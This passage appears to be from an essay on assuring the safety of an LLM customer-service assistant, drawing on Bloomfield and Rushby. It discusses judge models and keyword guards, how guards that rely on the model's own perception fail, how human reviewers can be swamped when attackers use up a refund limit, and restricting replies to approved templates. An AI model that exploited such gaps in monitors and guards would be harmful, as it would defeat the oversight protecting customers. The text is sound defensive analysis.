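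The retailer can make a similarly strong claim about privacy. If the software gives the LLM only the logged-in customer's records, the LLM can't reveal another customer's address from the order database. This argument would fail if the retailer had fine-tuned the LLM on other customers' letters.

No equivalent check supports the claim that the assistant never gives harmful advice. If a customer asks whether a kettle with a scorched plug is safe to use, a reply of yes is dangerous, but it contains no number to compare with a limit, and no record contradicts it. The retailer can test a random sample of replies, add a judge model and send some questions to staff. That would support a claim such as "on emails like last month's, fewer than one reply in a thousand contains advice that our product safety staff would call dangerous". This assurance is weak and doesn't cover people who are trying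 to get a bad answer.

### Dangers that simple guards cannot recognise

Many dangers are hard to recognise without machine learning, and a guard that uses machine learning is as difficult to assure as the model it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a central problem. A self-driving car's guard may check each manoeuvre perfectly, but if it relies on the driving software's perception of the road, it will approve a path that hits a pedestrian the software failed to detect. Safeguards inside an LLM have the same weakness, because they depend on how the LLM itself interprets an input such as an email.

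They propose putting a crude but assured guard behind more capable ones that nobody can fully assure. The retailer could have ordinary code look for words such as "smoke", "burn" and "shock", send a fixed safety message and pass the email to staff. This guard would wrongly flag an email from a customer shocked by the price and miss one from a customer whose kettle "tingles". A judge model in front of it would catch more, but the assured part of the claim would cover only the listed words.

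The fall from 52% to 20% suggests that models are improving quickly, which could support the trustworthiness perspective. However, Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that serious failures will decline as fast as minor ones. In an example they borrow, one system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second, so fixing the faults they have seen will barely improve the second system. Bloomfield and Rushby don't show that LLMs resemble the second system. If LLMs resemble the first, testing and retraining will achieve much more than this argument implies.

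Human reviewers also miss errors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. Even having the correct evidence may not help, as the 1989 crash of a British Midland airliner at Kegworth shows. The left engine had failed, but smoke in the cabin led the pilots to blame the right engine, because of how earlier versions of the aircraft drew in air. They shut down the working engine although several instruments showed that the fault was in the left one, and 47 people died. A clerk who has read the assistant's confident summary may likewise overlook the order record beside it.

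The retailer can reduce this risk by sending staff fewer cases, showing them the original email before the summary, and mixing in some requests that it knows to be fraudulent. The share of these that staff catch is evidence for the assurance case. The retailer should also check how review interacts with the other safeguards, because the system can fail even when every component works as designed. For example, if attackers use up the £500 limit by nine in the morning, every honest refund request for the rest of that day goes to staff, who may start approving requests without reading them.

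Open-ended harms are also hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no rules, while another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Code could not enforce even clearly written rules about tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or common sense. Some of these rules can be reworded so that code can enforce them. For example, "Do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks" calls for judgement, but a program can block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The drawback is that this will annoy customers who ask in any other way.

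The retailer could go further and restrict the LLM to choosing among forty replies that staff have approved. No email, however cleverly written, could then make it send any other reply. The LLM might still send cleaning instructions to someone whose kettle gives electric shocks, but that is a labelling error, which the retailer can count as it counts the spam filter's mistakes. The assistant would then be a classifier, and it could no longer answer questions that nobody had foreseen.
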